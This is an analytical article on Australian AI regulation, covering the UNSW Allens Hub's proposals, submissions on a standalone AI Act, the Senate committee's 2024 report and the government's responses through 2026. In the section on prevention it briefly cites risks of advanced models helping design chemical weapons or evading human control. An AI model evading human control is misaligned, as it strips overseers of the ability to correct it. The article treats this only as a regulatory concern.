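A card for CV-sorting software might show that the model is right 92% of the time overall but only 84% of the time for applicants over 60. A department could then decide not to buy the software. The hub wanted suppliers of generative AI to provide a card with every product they sold to the government, and wanted the government to publish the cards for the models it used. The hub did not say who should check the cards, although suppliers have a reason to leave out embarrassing results.

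The hub also proposed that the federal government become a "model user" of AI. It based the idea on the government's existing duty to act as a "model litigant", which broadly means behaving fairly in court cases. Parliament could create the new duty by amending the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013, and people could complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The hub wanted the government to carry out five of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations before the Ombudsman began handling these complaints. It did not list what a model user would have to do, so the standard would depend heavily on how officials wrote it.

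The hub wanted an ombuds with AI expertise to handle complaints about companies, and acknowledged that this might need more funding. It left open whether an existing body could do the job.

The hub thought the government was wrong to ask how to increase public trust in AI. People who trust computer systems too readily may not protect their privacy or challenge unlawful decisions. The hub wanted the government to make the systems trustworthy and leave the public suitably sceptical.

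### When to ban AI

The hub suggested prohibiting, or at least strongly restricting, AI where it would be the primary decision-maker in a process that would otherwise need careful human judgement, and where the result could be significant harm or a burden on human rights. Its two examples were the use of lethal force by police or the military, and formal dispute resolution, which it wanted to leave to human judges and juries.

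These examples are fairly clear, but the test could also cover decisions about child protection or asylum, which need careful judgement and can do great harm. The ban's scope would also depend on what "primary decision-maker" means. A judge who approves nearly every sentence that a program recommends is formally the decision-maker, and the hub did not say whether its ban would apply.

### Risk assessments and mandatory codes

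Question 19 was about how a risk-based approach might apply to general-purpose AI. In its answer, the hub focused on large language models and proposed assessing risk at two points. When choosing a model, an organisation should disclose the model's card and analyse the risks that follow from the biases listed there. It may conclude that it should not use the model. Anyone who then fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a particular purpose) should carry out another assessment, covering the new training data and the changed model.

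The hub suggested requiring public bodies to publish an accurate card for every model they fine-tune, along with the data they used and the model's "weights and biases". "Biases" here means some of the numbers that determine a model's output, not prejudices. Publishing this material would let outsiders check the work but could also expose personal information. A welfare agency that fine-tuned a model on letters from claimants, for example, could hardly publish those letters. Releasing the weights could also make it easier to carry out the attacks the hub warned about in its privacy proposals.

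Question 20 asked whether a risk-based approach should be voluntary or mandatory, and whom it should cover. The hub preferred mandatory codes that government, industry and other interested groups design together. It said recent experience with industry codes on misinformation suggested that, under self-regulation, companies take too long to write the codes and know much more than the regulator does. Designing codes jointly would help to close that knowledge gap. The hub expected the codes to work for public bodies, private companies, developers and deployers if enough different groups took part.

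The hub's answer gave no details of the misinformation codes. The hub also offered to have its authors facilitate the design process, so they had a modest stake in the approach they recommended.

### Do these controls contradict the case against AI law?

Several of these proposals require somebody to decide what counts as AI, although the hub had argued that the definition of AI is a poor basis for deciding what the law should cover. For example, a purchasing officer would have to know which products need a model card, and an AI ombuds would have to know which complaints to accept.

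The hub's preference for general statutes, with technology-specific detail in regulations and guidance, could reconcile the two positions. This approach suits model cards. The general principle is that a government should understand the systems it uses to make decisions, and a purchasing rule can require a card where one makes sense. If the rule's description of generative AI goes out of date, officials can rewrite it without going back to Parliament. The model user standard could work the same way and easily cover simpler software too.

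Mandatory codes are harder to fit into the hub's approach, because a code needs a statute to make it binding. General laws can do this, as when the 2024 privacy changes provided for the privacy regulator to draft a Children's Online Privacy Code. But a code under the Privacy Act can deal only with privacy, so this approach might require separate AI codes for consumer protection, discrimination and other fields. The hub did not say which statute its codes would come under, or whether there would be one code or many.

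The ombuds raises a problem that the hub itself identified. A person refused a loan seldom knows whether the bank used machine learning, a simple formula or an employee's judgment. An ombuds for automated decisions would be easier to use than one for AI, although some complaints would still go to the wrong body.

As the hub worded it, the proposed ban would stop a court from leaving the decision in a case to a machine-learning model but not to a fixed points table, even though the table might be cruder. Guidance could not fix this, because the ban would have to be in a statute or something equally binding. A ban on leaving such decisions to any automated system would fit the hub's general argument better.

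## The 2024 guardrails and the dispute over a standalone AI Act

The UNSW Allens Hub closed three months before the government published its proposals paper on mandatory guardrails. Allens's sponsorship ended on 1 June 2024, and the hub's final *Annual Report* (2024) lists 17 submissions since the start of 2023, none later than 10 May 2024. No hub response to the proposals paper is known, so it is unclear which of the three legal options the hub would have chosen. UNSW lists its own submission on the guardrails, but the university did not speak for the hub.

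### The hub's last submission on AI law

The UNSW Allens Hub (2024) and the UNSW Disability Innovation Institute made a joint submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 10 May. Only two of the 2023 submission's five signatories, Lyria Bennett Moses and Katharine Kemp, signed this one, but the position on AI law had not changed. The two groups wrote that the EU's AI Act relied on a "moment-in-time conception" of AI and complained that the American executive order on AI also seemed to focus on the technology. They recommended the Swiss position paper, as the 2023 submission had.

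The new argument was that AI makes mistakes more likely in some settings and less likely in others, so a law that applies to errors only where AI is involved could "create a regulatory skew that increases overall error".

Suppose a hospital's doctors miss 60 of every 1,000 tumours on scans, and a program would miss 40. If the law requires expensive testing and certification for the program but requires nothing of the doctors, the hospital may not buy it, and 20 more of every 1,000 tumours would be missed. The hub wanted lawmakers to identify the settings where errors do serious damage and reduce errors there, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

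The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, used the same reasoning in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), which it sent to the department in response to the proposals paper. The Commission wanted regulators to compare a self-driving car with a competent human driver, not with a world without road deaths. In remote areas short of medical staff, an imperfect diagnostic tool may be better than the care people would otherwise get.

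This is a good argument against holding AI to an impossible standard, but a weaker one against testing it. The hospital only knows that the program misses 40 tumours because somebody tested it. The hub also gave no example of an AI law that had raised the overall error rate. Whether a law would do so depends on how much compliance costs and how many safer systems the expense keeps off the market.

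On disability, the UNSW Allens Hub and its co-authors were more cautious. They discussed a proposal to use AI to help decide who gets funding from the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disability support. Systems built around statistical norms tend to handle unusual cases badly, and many people with disability have unusual needs. The submission called for introducing new systems carefully in such areas, evaluating them in partnership with the people affected, and monitoring them for harm over the long term. These steps resemble those the guardrails would later require for high-risk AI, although the hub did not ask for an AI statute to impose them.

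The submission also warned against legislating quickly on disinformation. After a wave of fake news during the pandemic, India tightened its rules for internet companies and online media. According to the hub, the rules did not prevent deepfakes in politics, but the government's response increased executive power and censorship. This is a reason to be careful with laws about speech, but a weaker argument against duties to test software and keep records, which give a government far fewer opportunities to silence anyone.

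### The case for a single Act

Thirteen researchers linked to the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a national research centre, made the fullest case for a standalone Act. In their submission on the proposals paper, Angus, Bailo, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024) argued that most Australian laws provide a remedy after someone has broken them and caused harm, and that few explicitly require an organisation to reduce the danger in advance. This lets companies rush AI to market without proper testing and leaves the people it harms to seek a remedy later.

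To address the worry that an AI law would soon be out of date, they also proposed that Parliament put the basic duties in an Act and leave the details, including what counts as high-risk, to disallowable instruments. These are binding rules that ministers or agencies can change without a new Act, though either house of Parliament can veto them. A central AI body, perhaps a temporary one, would keep the system current. The rules could be stricter for government than for business, and already heavily regulated sectors might be exempt.

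According to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024), three other members of the centre sat on the expert group that led the development of the proposal. None of the three signed the supportive submission.

The Australian Academy of Science (2024) preferred an Act because it would give developers consistent rules across the economy. It accepted that an Act would take longer than the other options, called this "a substantial risk", and said the guardrails would be useful only to the extent that they were introduced quickly. It also worried that the proposals paper focused too much on the consequences of current AI.

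The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN) represents phone and internet users. Its short submission, *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), supports an Act as a default for government and business, with rules for particular fields where necessary. ACCAN also wanted an independent regulator with enough money to enforce the Act. A default would appeal to consumers because the guardrails would apply to a company even if nobody had yet amended the law for its industry.

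### Existing regulators and existing laws

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which enforces privacy and freedom of information law, favoured the framework law. It broadly supported the guardrails and the approach to defining high risk, but did not want a new regulator to enforce the guardrails. The data guardrail, for example, overlaps with privacy, copyright and critical infrastructure law, so a new regulator would need to understand all three, and people might not know where to take a complaint.

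The OAIC also did not think that amending each field of law separately would be enough, since this would probably leave gaps and limit regulators to their current powers. Under a framework law, the OAIC could write many of the guardrails into binding privacy codes. It suggested strengthening the underlying laws first and then adding a way to enforce the guardrails. Regulators would also need to coordinate, perhaps through a body like the British forum for digital regulators, which has its own chief executive and staff.

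The OAIC, which described itself as "in many ways the default regulator of AI", had a stake in this answer because a separate AI regulator would take over some of that role. Its point about complaints is still valid despite that interest.

Of the bodies discussed here, the Productivity Commission came closest to the hub's position. It said the government should first check whether existing law deals with a risk, then clarify or amend that law if it does not, and introduce new regulation only if the benefits would exceed the costs. The Commission wanted any new rules to be technology-neutral where possible. It therefore ruled out a standalone Act but was willing to consider either of the other options.

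The hub argued that judges would have to work out what a new AI Act meant, and that a ruling in a competition case might not transfer easily to health care. Businesses and courts already have experience with the existing rules. Relying on those rules would also hold different technologies to the same standard, which was the hub's main concern.

The Commission and the hub both opposed regulating AI as a category, but they had different priorities. The Commission worried that unnecessary regulation would reduce productivity, and thought competition and companies' concern for their reputations might control some risks without new rules. The hub had asked for a stricter Privacy Act, a duty to test for discrimination and tighter limits on government decisions. A government that followed the Commission could therefore end up with much less law than one that followed the hub.

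### Prevention and compensation

The Productivity Commission argued that negligence and consumer law may be adequate where a harm is reversible and money can make up for it. An online shop whose software overcharges customers by $50 can refund them, but compensation can't undo a death caused by a faulty diagnostic program. The ADM+S researchers therefore have the better argument for irreversible harms, which the department had already singled out as a reason for preventive duties.

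This does not settle the argument over an Act, because technology-neutral laws can also be preventive. The hub had asked for systems to be tested for bias before they harmed anyone, and for privacy assessments before high-risk activities. The OAIC expected such assessments to overlap with the guardrail on risk management. But the government left the assessments out of its 2026 draft privacy Bill, so this approach has produced little so far.

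General-purpose AI is the harder case. The Productivity Commission wanted to wait to see how these models developed, arguing that rules based on speculation would be ineffective or too broad. It also thought Australia should mostly adopt international rules, since the country imports much of the technology. Waiting makes sense when the early harms are small enough to learn from, but it is a poor plan for the dangers described in *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the main regulatory chapter of the Senate committee's November 2024 report. These dangers include models that could help design chemical weapons or evade human control.

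Australia already has a preventive technology law, the Gene Technology Act, which regulates work with genetically modified organisms. Yusoff, in the *University of Western Australia Law Review*, proposes using its protections as a model for AI. The comparison works better for some AI than for the rest under the hub's test. A rule about dangerous capabilities in very advanced models could fit the problem fairly closely, but a rule about AI in hiring would miss employers who discriminate without using AI.

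### What a "high-risk" test can and cannot fix

A high-risk test exempts harmless AI systems but does not cover harmful systems that fall outside the definition of AI. Robodebt would have met several of the department's principles for high risk, but nobody would have applied them because it would have fallen outside the department's 2023 definition of AI.

In a 2025 article, Bello y Villarino and four co-authors proposed getting around this by applying risk-based regulation to all automated decision-making systems, whether a system learned its rules or a programmer wrote them. Bello y Villarino had also signed the ADM+S submission in favour of an AI Act, so supporting a general statute need not mean supporting a narrow definition. The broader category would still leave out decisions that people make without a computer.

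The test can also be too broad. The University of Sydney warned that treating every system built on a general-purpose model as high-risk would include some that pose little risk, and gave its own chatbots as an example. It asked whether the government meant to cover all these systems or only the underlying models. If all were covered, even a chatbot that only gives out a library's opening hours would be treated as high-risk.

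Another problem is choosing a baseline for measuring risk. The Productivity Commission thought many low-risk uses would count as high-risk if assessors compared them with a world in which nothing goes wrong. If the department added a comparison with current practice to its principles, it would answer much of the Commission's objection, and also the hub's argument about error, while keeping the guardrails.

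### One Act or many amendments

Supporters of a standalone Act expected it to be more coherent, and the Australian Academy of Science admitted that it would be slower. In response to the complaint that agencies might neglect piecemeal reform, the Productivity Commission said that governments control their own priorities and can give regulators more resources. That is true, but people might distrust the piecemeal approach because a government that controls its priorities can also give a reform low priority.

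Law reform has been slow since then. The review of the Privacy Act began in October 2020, and its second set of changes was still a draft at the end of August 2026. The ban on unfair trading practices took about three years to go from consultation to law. The hub's proposed changes to discrimination law would have to start from an earlier stage.

A single Act would not guarantee faster reform either. Canada introduced its AI bill in June 2022, and according to the Parliament of Australia, the Canadian House of Commons was still reviewing it in September 2024. An Australian Act also would not have removed the need to amend other laws, since the government planned to keep amending them under all three options. The advantage of an Act is that it could give people some protection in fields where Parliament had not yet reformed the law, though it would overlap with the reformed laws in other fields.

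### What the Senate committee recommended

In November 2024 the Senate committee recommended a standalone Act to regulate high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. It rejected the first option, amending existing laws separately, because it feared this would leave some rights unprotected and force Parliament to keep updating many statutes as AI developed. It saw merit in the framework law but preferred the standalone Act. It conceded that such an Act might duplicate existing rules, but thought the benefits for coordination, efficiency and consistency with other countries justified that risk.

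The committee also wanted general principles for identifying high-risk uses, with a list of examples that explicitly included general-purpose models. This recommendation raises the definition problem again, because a large language model is a technology, not a use. The committee included these models for practical reasons. Amazon, Google and Meta had avoided many of its questions about training data. When it gave Google a list of 28 products and asked which had supplied user data, Google replied only that it trained its models on publicly available data, and referred the committee to its privacy policy. The committee concluded that companies able to build such models could afford to meet stricter requirements for testing and transparency.

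The chapter uses the hub's joint submission selectively. It cites the submission twice, both times on bias, but omits the hub's objection to treating AI separately. One passage is about the NDIS. The other explains bias in AI using the hub's words about data that is poor or unsuited to its purpose. In the submission, those words describe predictions from data "more broadly", in a paragraph arguing that bias is not mainly a problem of AI.

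The committee also wrote that arguments for adapting existing laws came "particularly" from the big technology companies developing general-purpose models, but its own chapter shows wider support. The Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, wanted to use and adapt existing laws first, then identify gaps that needed specific regulation. The broadcaster SBS and the Governance Institute of Australia made related arguments. The hub held a similar view, though the chapter does not show this.

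### From the National AI Plan to the 2026 announcement

The government did not follow the committee. Before the government decided, the Productivity Commission had repeated its own earlier advice in its August 2025 draft recommendations. These recommendations, reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2025), called for AI regulation to build on "existing legal foundations" and for the government to finish its reviews of gaps in current rules.

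Industry Minister Tim Ayres launched the National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 at the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, and presented the decision to avoid a standalone Act as pragmatic. A commentary published by the Lowy Institute called the reliance on older laws "a structural gamble" and said Ayres had not explained how Australia would handle risks that cut across privacy, employment, competition and national security at once. An academic quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2025) worried that technology companies would conclude they could put profit before safety.

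The Australian Government (2026) replied to the Senate committee in March 2026. It grouped the recommendations by subject and never expressly accepted or rejected the proposal for an Act. It said that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and its list of those laws included all four fields the hub had wanted to reform. It set aside $29.8 million over four years for an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators, but said the institute "will not be a regulator".

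Some measures in the response suit the hub's approach well. A 2024 amendment to the Criminal Code clarified that the offences for sharing sexual material without consent cover material made or altered with AI "or other technologies". The government was also preparing a technology-neutral framework for automated decisions in public services, following recommendations by the Robodebt royal commission. The framework would cover more than AI, as the hub had urged for government decisions.

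The government's reasons only partly overlapped with the hub's. It wanted the framework for automated decisions to be technology-neutral so it could apply to emerging technologies, which resembles the hub's argument about laws going out of date. For AI in general, the government relied on the strength of Australia's existing protections, whereas the hub had called for reform because it thought those protections were often inadequate. The government also did not make the hub's argument that a definition of AI would leave out people harmed in the same way by other means.

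The government's response does not cite the UNSW Allens Hub. The hub reported in 2024 that changes in AI regulation had "aligned with our recommendations", but it did not identify the changes, and the government was still working towards the guardrails at the time. The Productivity Commission gave similar advice much closer to the decision. This evidence does not show what influence, if any, the hub had.

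The policy changed again later in 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for AI companies and a new safety regulator. In March the government had planned only an advisory institute. Of the three options in the 2024 proposals paper, only the standalone Act involved an AI regulator, but Parliament could create one without adopting the rest of that option. Until Parliament legislates for the new safeguards, AI companies remain subject to existing privacy, consumer, discrimination and other laws, including those the hub wanted to reform.
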